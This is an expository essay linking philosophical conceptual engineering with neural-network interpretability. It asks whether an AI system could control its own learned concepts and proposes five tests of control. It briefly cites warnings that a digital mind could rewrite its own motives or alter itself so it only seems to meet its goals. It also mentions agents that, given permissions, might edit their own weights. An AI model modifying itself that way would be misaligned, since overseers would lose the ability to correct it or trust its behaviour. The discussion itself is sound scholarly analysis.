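# Whether neural networks control their own learned representations

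## Why an AI system might seem able to revise its own concepts

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic with a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic process called training, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network does its task well. During training, the network develops internal patterns that match concepts people recognize, such as a color, a city or a language. Whether a network can change these patterns itself, for its own reasons, is a question for two fields. Conceptual engineering is the branch of philosophy that asks how people can assess and improve their concepts, and interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside networks.

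In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union, which sets official names in astronomy, voted to define a planet of the solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared other objects from the neighborhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. The vote was quick, but the new definition was slow to spread. Publishers had to revise textbooks, teachers had to change their lessons, and some planetary scientists still use the word in their own way.

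Suppose a user tells a language model, a network that has learned to continue text, that for the rest of the conversation "planet" means any body that orbits the Sun directly and is round under its own gravity. If the user then asks for a list of planets, a current chat model will usually include Pluto, Eris and Ceres. In a new conversation without the instruction, the list goes back to eight. The change happened immediately, at the user's request, and did not alter the model's weights.

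### Conceptual engineering and its implementation problem

Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, point out that the astronomers' vote and public disputes over the meaning of "marriage" are among the standard examples in the philosophical literature. Their own example is a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on major targets are always acts of war. She might be reporting what people already mean by "war", or describing what war really is. If she is instead proposing a concept of war that people ought to have, whatever they mean by the word now, she is doing conceptual engineering.

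Herman Cappelen's introduction to *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) describes conceptual engineering as assessing "representational devices" (concepts, words or their meanings), proposing improvements to them, and trying to put those improvements into practice. A concept can be defective because it leads to bad reasoning, blocks progress in a theory, does moral or political harm, or has an incoherent or incomplete meaning. *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (Chalmers 2020) defines the field in nearly the same way, as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts, and compares it with software engineering. A programmer implements a new program by having a computer run it, while a conceptual engineer implements a new concept by having people come to grasp it. With an AI system, these two kinds of implementation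 seem to merge.

The idea of revising concepts goes back to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1950 called explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that is more useful in science. *Conceptual engineering* (Thomasson, 2021) describes his criteria. The new concept should fit into a system of precise concepts, be fruitful (help to formulate many general laws), be simple, and stay similar to the old one. Carnap's example was "fish". When the word covered sea creatures in general, biologists could say little that was true of all of them, so a narrower concept was more useful. Peter Strawson objected that explicating an everyday concept changes the subject, because an exact substitute doesn't help someone who is puzzled about the ordinary notion. The same worry applies to a neural network, where a large enough edit may replace a concept with a different one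 instead of improving it.

Designing a better concept is usually easier than getting people to adopt it. Philosophers call the difficulty of adoption the implementation problem, and Cappelen gave it its most pessimistic form in *Fixing Language* (2018). He claimed that the factors that fix a word's meaning are "too complex, messy, nonsystematic, amorphous, and unstable" for anyone to grasp fully, and that we do not control them. Koch and colleagues quote both claims. One could accept either claim without the other, since people control many things without understanding them, and many things they do understand, such as the weather, are beyond their control.

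Both claims rest on semantic externalism, the view that the meaning of a word depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as what experts in the community think, how people first introduced the word, and what the world is like. Cappelen explains how the lack of control follows in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*. History helps fix meaning, and nobody can change history or even know much of it. Patterns of use also help fix meaning, and for an English word these consist of billions of speech events over a very long time. Even someone who knew all these facts would not know how they determine a meaning, since nobody knows the rule that leads from use to meaning.

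A speaker might be unable to control what her words mean even if externalism is false and meanings depend only on what is inside her. On this internalist view, conceptual change does look comparatively easy, since she could presumably change meanings without consulting anybody. Burgess and Plunkett say it looks easy in a passage that Cappelen quotes in the volume by Burgess and colleagues, but Cappelen disagrees. A meaning might depend entirely on features of a person that she cannot control. Even if it depends on something she can control, such as her intentions, the relation between intentions and meanings could be so complicated that the word ends up meaning something other than what she intended.

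Cappelen thinks conceptual engineering may still be worthwhile, just as arguing about crime in Baltimore may be worthwhile even though it will hardly affect the crime rate. He says much the same in *Fixing Language*. *Review of Fixing Language* objects that if meaning change has so little to do with anyone's intentions, it is like an earthquake, which people can study and prepare for but have no reason to try to cause. The reviewer also doubts that Cappelen's conclusion follows from externalism. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and now names an island, because enough speakers came to use it that way. Given time, a group could bring about a shift like this on purpose, which the reviewer calls collective long-range control.

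Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, reaches a similar difficulty without relying on externalism. He separates what a word means in a language (semantic meaning) from what a person means by it on an occasion (speaker's meaning). A speaker can announce that she will use "dog" to mean cats for the next minute, and her listeners will then understand "dogs purr" as a remark about cats. During that minute, the English word "dog" still refers to dogs. It would still do so even if she published a paper declaring the change permanent and gathered loyal followers. Deutsch grants that meanings do shift, since "meat" once referred to food in general. But he argues that nobody knows which steps would produce such a shift on purpose, how many speakers would have to take them, or for how long.

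Conceptual engineers therefore face a dilemma. They have no idea how to change a term's public meaning. They can change its speaker's meaning simply by stipulating a new one, but such a trivial change hardly deserves to be called engineering. Deutsch allows an exception for newly coined terms, which have no earlier meaning to replace.

Sigurd Jorem, whose position Thomasson summarizes, accepts that changing the standing meaning of an existing word may be infeasible, but replies that there are three other ways to implement a proposal. Speakers can change what they themselves mean by the word. They can modulate its meaning, shifting what it conveys in a particular context while its dictionary meaning stays the same. Or they can build a different language in which the word has the new meaning from the start. Jorem thinks that some of these options are feasible and worth the effort, and that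 this is enough to make the problem less worrying.

Matsui (2024), in *Local Conceptual Engineering in a Linguistic Subgroup and the Implementation Problem*, thinks the two sides use the wrong standards for success. It is too demanding to require a whole society to change its usage, but one listener understanding one speaker is not enough, since the new meaning may then have no lasting effect. He describes five stages: everybody follows the old convention, one person departs from it, others imitate her, a subgroup settles into a dialect in which the word has the new meaning, and the dialect spreads to the wider community. A concept that gets only as far as the subgroup's dialect can still be a real achievement.

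When the chat model adds Pluto to its list, it does something like what Deutsch's speaker does for a minute with "dog". The change is easy to make but lasts for only one conversation. If an AI system could do no more than this, it would be no better able than we are to revise its concepts. We might expect it to do more because its whole conceptual scheme, unlike an English speaker's, seems to be stored in a file.

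### The reversal argument

The argument that an AI system can revise its own concepts reverses the implementation problem. This version of the argument is a reconstruction from claims that different authors make separately and for different purposes.

1. An AI system's concepts are in its weights.
2. Weights are editable: they are numbers in computer memory, and a program with the right permissions can overwrite any of them.
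3. No community has to be persuaded before an edit takes effect.
4. Therefore the system can revise its concepts at will.

The claim that concepts are in the weights assumes a particular view of what concepts are. Thomasson reports a psychological view, defended by Manuel Gustavo Isaac, on which a concept is a body of information about a category that a thinker uses to classify things, plan actions and draw inferences. A network clearly has something that plays part of this role, and its weights determine how it does so. An externalist will answer that when a model prints the word "planet", the word has its English meaning regardless of the model's weights. Even if that is right, the argument stands, because an AI system that rewired itself would classify and infer differently without changing English, and for many purposes this difference is what matters. Koch and colleagues report that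 Édouard Machery makes the corresponding point about people. He holds that conceptual engineers really want better performance in tasks such as drawing reliable inferences, and that talk of word meanings is a detour.

There is an older literature on editing digital minds. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, writes that a digital mind with access to its source code may directly change how it thinks, or make a changed version of itself. It could make thousands or millions of copies, try a different modification on each, test them over a long period and delete those that did worse. It might also try to prove in advance what a modification would do. Sotala adds that such a mind could change its own motives, and warns that it could alter itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals.

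But the argument leaves out Sotala's condition that the mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which modifications make sense. He expected that designers could meet this condition by making an artificial intelligence easy to understand, perhaps with its design documents at hand, and he thought that uploads (copies of human brains in software) would have a harder time. In this respect, neural networks have turned out to be more like uploads. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and a competent programmer can read it, but it contains only instructions for multiplying and adding. What the model has learned about planets is in its weights, which come with no documentation. In Sotala's simplest case of self-improvement, a system finds a paper describing a better version of one of its algorithms and swaps it in. A system can't swap out a learned concept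 this way, because the concept has no labeled place in the file where a replacement could go.

The most attractive part of the argument is that a network has no community, and this point is correct but limited. Cappelen derives our lack of control over English from three facts, but two of them don't prevent control over a network. Training shaped the weights, but once they exist, their history makes no difference to how the network runs. The number of weights isn't an obstacle either, because a program can overwrite billions of them in minutes, whereas nobody can change billions of past speech events. The third fact, that the relation between the base facts and the meanings is unknown, still applies. Nobody has a general rule for determining which concepts a network has from an arbitrary set of weights, or which weights to alter so that one concept changes as intended. Of Cappelen's two claims,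 inscrutability therefore applies to networks much better than lack of access does.

The argument is also missing a step. Editable weights are weights that someone can edit, just as someone can edit a spreadsheet that has no control over its own contents. For the conclusion to follow, the system itself must have permission to edit its weights, be able to tell which edit would produce the intended change, and decide to make that edit based on its own assessment of the concept. Whether any existing network meets these conditions is an empirical question.

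### How a network stores and uses what it has learned

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has an attention component, which moves information between token positions, and another component that processes each position separately. Finally, the model computes a probability for each possible next token.

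The **weights** are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The **activations** are the temporary numbers the network computes while it processes one input. The weights are like the wiring of a calculator, and the activations are like the figures that pass through it during one sum. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has about 124 million weights, and current models have many times more.

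Among the activations one set has a special place. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the **residual stream**. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + output of the position-by-position component

In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain available to much later ones.

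A **representation** is a pattern in the activations, produced by the network's weights, that carries information about something and that the network uses in later computation. Many representations appear to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, called a **concept direction**. The further a vector extends along this direction, the more strongly the concept is present. To find the direction for planets, a researcher can run the model on many passages about planets and many on other subjects, record the residual stream at some layer, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first to get a vector v. For a new passage with activation x, the score x · v, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, measures how strongly the concept is present. In a toy model whose vectors have only two numbers, with v = (0.6, 0.8), a passage with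 activation (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and one with activation (−1, 0.5) scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from the activations. The usual kind computes w · x + b and turns the result into a probability. Researchers fit the vector w and the number b to labeled examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, since the probe can pick up a trace that no later layer uses. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers add a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model runs, or remove the component along v, and see whether the output changes as expected.

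Training works on the weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. A measure of error, the loss, is high when this probability is low. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability, which gives a loss of about 1.39 when the model gave the right token a chance of one in four and about 0.69 when it gave it one in two. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The collection of these rates is the gradient, and **gradient descent** moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

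new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, one training step changes the weight to 0.48. Training repeats this for all the weights together, over enormous amounts of text. No one writes concepts into the network. If it ends up with a direction for planets, that is because having one helped lower the loss.

Running a model and training it are different operations. When a person chats with a model, the computer uses the weights to compute activations but leaves the weights unchanged. Earlier parts of the conversation influence later ones only because they remain in the model's context, the text it is processing. Making a lasting change to the weights requires training, a separate procedure with its own data and measure of error, which someone has to start.

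"Changing a concept" can mean either engaging it or revising it. To **engage** a concept is to make an existing representation temporarily more or less active without changing what it stands for, as when a mention of Saturn raises the activation along the planet direction. To **revise** a concept is to change what the representation responds to or which inferences it supports, so that, for instance, descriptions of Pluto begin to activate it. In the conversation about Pluto, the model's answers changed while its weights stayed the same. The model may have altered its representation of planets for the length of the conversation, or it may have kept that representation unchanged and followed an extra rule about which objects to list. Its answers alone are not enough to determine which happened. They do show that context also affects how a network classifies things, so the premise that a system's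 concepts are in its weights needs to be qualified.

### Three doubts about the argument

With these terms in hand, the doubts about the reversal argument become specific enough to test.

One objection is that networks don't store a concept as a single entry that could be looked up and overwritten, as the argument assumes. In a trained network, a concept depends on a great many weights, and each of those weights helps compute many other things. Networks even seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions by letting directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. An edit meant for "planet" may therefore disturb "moon", "orbit" or something with no obvious connection to astronomy. If edits usually have such side effects, a system that can overwrite any of its weights can't necessarily change a particular concept.

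Another doubt is that a network has limited access to itself. A transformer receives tokens as input, and nothing in its ordinary operation shows it its weights. Pasting them in as text would not help much, because GPT-2 small, for example, has 124 million weights but can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time. Later models handle much longer texts, but they also have far more weights, and a list of numbers would still leave them with Sotala's problem of understanding what the numbers do. Activations are more promising. Later layers read what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so a model might be able to detect and report something about its own current representations. Experiments are needed to determine whether models can do this or only produce plausible self-descriptions learned from human writing.

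The remaining doubt is that changes to a model's concepts come mainly from outside it. In nearly all training, people at a company or laboratory choose the data, the objective and the update rule, and the model's concepts change as a result. This is external training, and the model is not revising its own concepts. In some cases the model has a larger role, because it produces the examples, instructions or judgments for its own training. Even then, somebody else has usually decided that the training should happen and what counts as an improvement. A network could therefore acquire much better concepts, through lasting and precise changes, without controlling any of those changes.

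## What counts as control over a concept

To say when a network would control a change to its concepts, we need a definition of control. Cappelen declined to give one because he trusted readers to understand the English word. Steffen Koch thinks the ordinary understanding is too loose here. In *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering* (2018), he distinguishes several kinds of control and argues that people have at least one of them over what their words mean.

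### Kinds of control

A person has **immediate control** over something if a single uninterrupted action of hers is sufficiently likely to bring it about. Koch adapts this definition from the philosopher William Alston and gives raising an arm and turning on a light as examples. Nobody can safely lower their blood pressure in a single action, but many people can do it through a series of actions over months, which Koch calls **long-range control**. Neither kind requires certainty. A typist controls which letters appear on the screen even though the computer might crash.

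Koch adds in a footnote that the person must have some grounds for deciding which actions will lead to the result. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination could open it by dialing the right numbers, but she doesn't control whether it opens. The same is true of a network's weights as long as nobody knows which ones to alter.

A group can also have control. Voters together control who wins an election, although no single voter does, and each has to perform only one action. Reducing carbon emissions takes many people and many years, so humanity has at most collective long-range control over the climate.

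Koch uses causal theories of reference, which tie the present meaning of a word to past events, to find out which kinds of control people have over meanings. In Saul Kripke's version, somebody first names a thing or a kind, and later speakers inherit the reference by intending to use the word as their teachers did. Koch tests the theory with a variation on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. In 1750 a woman called Mary lands on a distant planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. When she says "There is even water on this planet!", she is wrong, because her word refers to H2O. After decades of drinking the local liquid and washing in it, she says that there is so much water here, and now she seems to be right, because the reference of her word has changed without anybody intending it.

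Kripke's theory has trouble explaining this, since Mary always meant to use "water" as she had learned it. Theories by Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt explain it better. On Evans's view, a word refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. When Mary arrives, nearly all her information about "water" comes from H2O, and by the end of her life most of it comes from XYZ. On Devitt's view, there can be stages in between when she refers partly to each liquid, for example if 70 percent of the grounding of her thoughts came from one and 30 percent from the other.

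A process like this can also be deliberate. Suppose the settlers discover the chemical difference and decide to transfer the word to the local liquid. They can use "water" for XYZ in their science, medical advice and warnings to children until XYZ is the main source of what they associate with the word. A vote would not change the reference at once, and Mary could not change it alone, because what other people say also affects her associations. Koch concludes that the settlers have collective long-range control over the word. He thinks this is enough to make conceptual engineering worthwhile, just as the same kind of control over the climate is enough to make climate policy worthwhile.

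The argument shows how a deliberate change of reference could happen, but is less informative about how likely it is. Koch's definition requires that the actions probably succeed if enough people take them, and his example assumes that the settlers cooperate. Deutsch's question of how many speakers would be needed, and for how long, remains unanswered.

### Which part of a concept a network could change

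Mary depends on other speakers because the concept is tied to a public word. But much of what people want from a better concept concerns their own thinking. Koch's *Engineering what?* therefore divides a concept's content in two. Its referential content is what the concept is about. Its cognitive content consists of the mental states that dispose someone to use the word, such as beliefs, images and typical examples. These states guide how she classifies things and what she infers about them.

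A farmer and a person who has seen cows only on television both refer to cows, but the farmer's beliefs about them are much more accurate. Their concepts therefore have the same referential content but different cognitive content. Conversely, if all one person knows about blue whales is that they are ocean mammals over 40 feet long, and another person knows only the same about Greenland whales, their concepts have the same cognitive content but refer to different animals.

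On Koch's account, cognitive content is easier to change than referential content. Education and science change it all the time, and although this can be hard, it is partly under our control. Referential content depends on which things in the world have caused the relevant mental states, so it changes more slowly, and changing it usually requires other people.

Koch wrote this account for thinkers with mental states. To apply it to a network, we have to replace the mental states with the representations that lead the network to use a word. An edit to the weights could then directly change something like cognitive content. After a suitable edit, a model might classify Ceres as a planet and draw the same inferences about it as it does about Mars.

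Whether a model's words refer to anything is disputed. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that names in a model's output refer to the same things as they do in human speech, because the model can inherit reference from its training data. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) describes this strategy as needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but holds that the model's output can still have meaning and be true or false.

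If Koch is right, an internal edit has little direct effect on reference, since it adds no new contact with the world. But it might affect reference indirectly. If a model's information about a word came from two sources, deleting the information from the main source could make the other source dominant.

A change in cognitive content alone also causes problems. Koch imagines a marine biologist, Amy, in a community where "fish" includes whales. If she persuades people to stop calling whales fish while the meaning of the word stays the same, they will start to say many false things, which Koch calls linguistic confusion. A model that privately adopted a broader concept of a planet would have the same problem when talking with users who follow the astronomers' definition. The useful comparison between networks and people is about cognitive content, because that is what a network has the best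 chance of changing, and psychologists have measured how well people change it.

### How well people reason with an unfamiliar sense

People often fail to follow a definition they have accepted. In *Conceptual control*, Fischer uses "conceptual control" to mean a thinker's ability to bring her judgments, reading and reasoning into line with an explanation of what a word is supposed to mean. Someone could give a word a new sense and still lack this ability.

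The problem comes from how people understand words with several related senses. Within about a quarter of a second, a word activates a stereotype, a set of features typical of the things or events it describes. The stereotype for "see" includes looking at the thing, knowing what it is, and having it in front of you. To understand "Jack saw Jane's point", a reader keeps the features about knowledge and suppresses those about space. Fischer hypothesizes that suppression fails when one sense is much more prominent than the rest, readers use its stereotype to interpret a rarer sense, and only some of the stereotype's closely linked features apply. The relevant features then keep reactivating the irrelevant ones. Fischer calls the result linguistic salience bias.

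He and Paul Engelhardt tested this in four studies. Participants read sentences such as "Joe sees the problems that lie ahead" and "Jack sees the problems he left behind". In both, "sees" means roughly "knows about", so it should not matter where the problems are. If readers still infer that whatever Jack sees is in front of him, the words "he left behind" will conflict with that inference and take more effort to process. One study used plausibility rankings, another measured reading times by tracking eye movements, and two measured participants' pupils, which widen with mental effort. *Lingering stereotypes* (Fischer and Engelhardt, 2019) is one of the pupil studies.

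Pupils widened and reading slowed at "he left behind", as the hypothesis predicted. The effect also appeared in people's judgments of plausibility. In a preliminary study, participants found it more plausible that Jack knows what problems he had in the past than that Joe knows what problems he will have in the future. When the sentences used "sees", participants instead rated the one about problems ahead as more plausible. Yet participants in another preliminary study were highly confident that spatial inferences of this kind usually lead to false conclusions, so people can evidently be influenced by an inference even when they know it is bad.

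Fischer reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so his review gives no human error rate to compare with a model's. The studies also use a long-established sense of "see", meaning "know", and don't directly test one that participants have just learned. A new sense should, if anything, be harder, but that is an inference.

Research on the word "zombie" comes closer to the case of a stipulated definition. In philosophy, following Chalmers, a zombie is a being physically and behaviorally identical to a human but without conscious experience. Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie intuitions*, found that calling such a being a "zombie" or a "duplicate" affected whether people judged it conceivable. According to Liu's (2022) summary in *All is Dark Inside*, most participants did not find the being conceivable, at least at first sight, when the word was "duplicate". Frankish (2022),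 in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories*, objects that "duplicate" may itself bias people. If so, the study doesn't establish what people would think without bias, but it still shows that word choice can affect judgments about a case whose definition stays the same.

Experts can make this kind of error too. The philosopher A. J. Ayer introduced a special sense of "see" in which Macbeth can see a dagger that isn't there. Fischer reconstructs Ayer's argument and finds that it needs the assumption that if Macbeth saw a real dagger, there was a real dagger there. That holds for the ordinary sense of "see" but not for the one Ayer had just defined. Fischer also argues that a label such as "in a special sense" does not prevent the error, because it does nothing to suppress the unwanted features of the ordinary sense.

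People do better when a new sense only adds information to the usual stereotype. For example, "I saw the doctor yesterday" adds a medical appointment to ordinary seeing, and readers understand it easily. Wide use of a new sense may also help. Words like "homophobic" still lead readers to think of a mental health condition, but early findings suggest that this association no longer affects their further reasoning.

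Old ideas can persist under new ones even when no word is involved. Fischer describes an experiment by Arvid Guterstam and colleagues in which participants judged how far an object could tilt before it fell. When the picture showed someone looking at the object, their answers shifted as if the gaze were pushing it with a force of one hundredth of a newton, although 95 percent of participants rejected the idea that eyes emit beams.

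The human baseline for judging networks is therefore well below perfect consistency. If a model accepts a new definition of "planet" but sometimes makes an inference that fits only the old one, that alone doesn't show it has less control than a person. A fair comparison would give the model and people the same kind of definition, since people handle definitions that add features much better than definitions that remove typical ones.

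### Institutions and the degree of control

Fischer describes psychological limits on control over concepts, but control also depends on social arrangements. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, give the example of medicine. The World Health Organization regularly revises its International Classification of Diseases, and training and professional rules spread the new categories to doctors, insurers, regulators and drug companies. Legal systems also give particular bodies authority over legal concepts and train lawyers to follow them. Queloz and Bieber call the degree of control someone has over a concept's uptake "a politically malleable parameter".

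Queloz and Bieber argue against extending this power to a whole society, because its holders could abuse it and it would undermine democratic consent. A government that controlled its citizens' concept of legitimacy could define its own rule as legitimate, and the citizens' consent would then no longer limit its power. They find such control acceptable within a profession if those who exercise it stay within their domain, are open about what they do, and answer to people who can remove them.

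A developer decides whether an AI model can keep notes between conversations, start a training run or write to a file of weights. A model that fails to change its own concepts may therefore lack the ability, or it may lack only permission, which a developer could quickly grant. Experiments should distinguish between these two explanations.

If a developer trains a model to approve of whatever concepts the developer prefers, the model's approval is weak evidence that it has assessed them. But requiring the model to use standards that no one else has influenced would be too strict. As Queloz and Bieber note, if we excluded every concept that people adopted partly because of someone's power, we would have none left to think with.

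### Being controllable and having control

In engineering, control theory studies how inputs can bring a system into a desired state. A simple example is a counter that adds whatever number a user types:

new total = old total + input

If a counter adds each number a user types to its total, the user can change the total from 3 to 10 by typing 7, and from any value to any other in one step. The counter is therefore fully controllable, even though it has no control over its total.

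Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, apply this theory to language models. They treat the model's current context, a window of recent tokens, as its state. If x is the context, u is the user's input, w stands for the weights and k counts the turns, a conversation follows the rule

x(k+1) = F_w(x(k), u(k))

Here the function F_w includes the model's own reply, which varies because token selection is partly random. The **reachable set** from a starting point contains every complete sentence the model could generate from it. Since random selection makes almost any sentence possible, Soatto and colleagues also define a narrower set that contains only sentences whose probability is at least some threshold θ. They call a model **controllable** if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads the model to generate it with probability close to 1 in a finite number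 of steps. A sentence is meaningful, roughly, if a person could have written it and posted it online.

They conclude that a well-trained chat model is controllable in this sense, provided that sentences with the same meaning count as one. The conclusion rests on assumptions about how such a model maps inputs to outputs, including that input meanings and output meanings correspond nearly one-to-one. They note that an exhaustive search for suitable inputs would be impossible in practice, so the result is theoretical and not a measurement of any particular chatbot.

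Even if the assumptions hold, the result concerns control by the user. The input u comes from outside, and Soatto and colleagues describe the human as the controller. They conclude that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot anywhere and that designers need safeguards against this. The weights w also stay fixed, as in any conversation. High controllability may even reduce a system's own control, because a model that any user can push into any state cannot keep to a concept it has judged better.

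A thermostat controls a room's temperature by measuring it, comparing it with a target, and turning the heating on or off to reduce the difference. For a network to control one of its concepts, some part of the network or of the software around it would similarly have to register how the concept currently functions, compare this with a standard, and act on the difference. But a thermostat doesn't choose its target, so even a system with this kind of feedback might only be carrying out somebody else's decision.

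### Whose control is in question

"AI system" can mean several things, which differ in what they can change. The weights, for example, are only a file and can't edit themselves.

A conversation is a process whose later steps respond to earlier ones. In an ordinary chat product, it can change only its own context, and the change ends when the conversation does. Thousands of conversations may run on copies of the same weights. If one of them could rewrite the shared weights file, it would also change the concepts used in all the others.

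The trained assistant character is the fairly stable set of traits, values and habits of judgment that a developer trains into a chat model. Because it recurs across conversations, it could plausibly have standards for assessing a concept. It can act only in the conversations in which it appears.

An agent is a model together with software that lets it run programs, read and write files, and work on a task over many steps. With the right permissions, an agent could start a training run or edit a file of weights, so it may have means of control that a model in a plain conversation lacks. The developer is usually a company, and because it runs the external training, its staff already have a good deal of collective long-range control over a model's concepts.

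One party can control a change to a concept while others do not. If a company's engineers retrain a model so that its concept of a planet includes Ceres, the company controls the change and the assistant character does not, even if the new concept suits the character. If an agent edits the weights of a separate copy of itself, it may have controlled the copy's concept without changing its own. A claim about control should therefore name both the controller and the network whose concept changes.

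### Five tests for control

These distinctions lead to a working definition. A system controls a change to one of its concepts to the extent that the change passes five tests:

1. **Target.** The system picks out the concept it is going to change and has some grounds for choosing the means. This includes Koch's condition about knowledge.
2. **Effect.** The attempt produces the intended change in how the system classifies things or what it infers. Occasional lapses are compatible with passing, since people have them too.
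3. **Specificity.** Unrelated concepts and abilities stay roughly as they were. Changes that follow from the new definition don't count against it.
4. **Persistence.** The change lasts beyond the occasion, without anyone having to restate the definition each time.
5. **Source.** The change happens because the system judged the new concept to be better by standards it applies itself, and would not have happened if that judgment had gone the other way.

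The source test doesn't require the system to have invented its standards, because no human could meet that requirement. All five tests are matters of degree, and a system can do well on some and badly on others.

Many chemistry students learn that an acid is a substance that donates a proton, the nucleus of a hydrogen atom. The chemist Gilbert Lewis defined an acid more broadly, as anything that accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it has no proton to donate, but it is an acid in Lewis's sense because it accepts a pair of electrons from ammonia. A chemist who studies catalysts might notice that the narrower concept separates reactions that work in similar ways, and decide to use Lewis's definition in her research.

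She passes the target test easily, because she knows which concept she wants to change and has a textbook that explains how. The effect takes longer. She soon classifies boron trifluoride correctly when she thinks about it, but the new definition cancels a feature that was typical of acids, and Fischer's findings predict lapses in such cases. For some time she may catch herself looking for a hydrogen atom. If she writes "Lewis acid", as chemists do, her readers will know which definition she means, though by Fischer's account the label may not stop the old inference.

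Her concept of a base has to change as well, from something that accepts a proton to something that donates a pair of electrons. This follows from the new definition, so it doesn't make the change less specific. The change would be less specific if she also began to misjudge which metals rust. It persists if she still reasons with the new concept months later, without the textbook. It also passes the source test, since she compared the two definitions for her own purposes and would have kept the old one if it had served them better. This is true even though her teachers gave her most of her ideas about what makes a good scientific concept. She has individual long-range control over the cognitive content of her concept, though not over what "acid" means in English.

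Suppose a student learns Lewis's definition only because it will be on the exam. He may pass the first four tests as well as the chemist does, but he fails the fifth if he would have learned any other definition just as readily. In a more extreme case, an employer secretly gives a sleeping worker a treatment that makes her reason perfectly with Lewis's concept for the rest of her life. The change is effective, specific and permanent, but she neither picked out the concept nor judged it to be better, so her employer has the control.

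## How a network stores concepts and why single concepts are hard to edit

Researchers can read and overwrite every weight in many neural networks, but they have no treatment that changes exactly one concept, as the employer in the last example does. A system with permission to edit its own weights would face the same difficulties, because it would start with the same methods. It could do better only if it were a better researcher or could detect something about its own representations that researchers can't.

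### More concepts than dimensions

Most of the entries in a concept direction are usually nonzero, so each concept is spread across the whole vector and each entry contributes to many concepts. Researchers call this a distributed representation. In superposition, a network also represents more concepts than the vector has entries. A model that writes about astronomy, cooking and contract law probably has to do this. Researchers have demonstrated superposition in small networks, but in large ones it is still a well-supported hypothesis.

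Three concepts can share a vector of two numbers if their directions point as far apart as possible, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three concepts score 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer can set the negative scores to zero and get the right answer. But when the first two concepts are both present, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and each scores only 0.5. Superposition works well as long as few concepts are present at once.

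Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, describe this mathematically. Each feature j has a strength z_j and a representation vector a_j, and the activation is the sum of all the vectors z_j a_j. To read feature i, a probe multiplies the activation by a probe vector b_i, which gives

reading of i = z_1 (b_i · a_1) + z_2 (b_i · a_2) + … + z_m (b_i · a_m)

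Ideally b_i · a_i is 1 and all the other products are 0. If another product isn't 0, the presence of one feature alters the reading of another, which is called interference. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are present at a time, a vector with roughly k² log m entries is enough to read all of them with a small error, and that the vector can't be much shorter. Since the required length grows only with the logarithm of m, a modest increase in length allows many times more features.

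They also show that the representation vectors of two features may overlap heavily without causing interference, as long as the probe vector for each feature is nearly perpendicular to the representation vector of the other. Suppose a network represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8). The probe vectors (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" then read both features perfectly. But a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be bad for changing it. If a researcher adds the "cat" probe vector to the activation to strengthen "cat", the reading for "happy" falls by 0.94.

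### Whether a concept is a single direction

So far, each feature has had its own direction. The idea that networks represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the intuition that the simplest way for a network to tell inputs apart by a feature such as furriness is to place them along a line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that much of a network's arithmetic is linear, and linear operations can use a direction with little distortion.

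The first evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey, also cites linear probes that recover parts of speech, names, places and times from the activations of language models. For some features, such as sentiment and refusal (a chat model's tendency to decline certain requests), pushing activations along that feature's direction changes the output as expected.

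Bartoszcze and colleagues find much more support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, than for the strong version, that all are. Their example of a non-linear representation is the board state in a network trained on game moves, but Garg and colleagues list game state among the things that linear probes can read. Such results can depend on which concept the researcher looks for, since a network might track "my piece" and "the opponent's piece" instead of "black piece" and "white piece".

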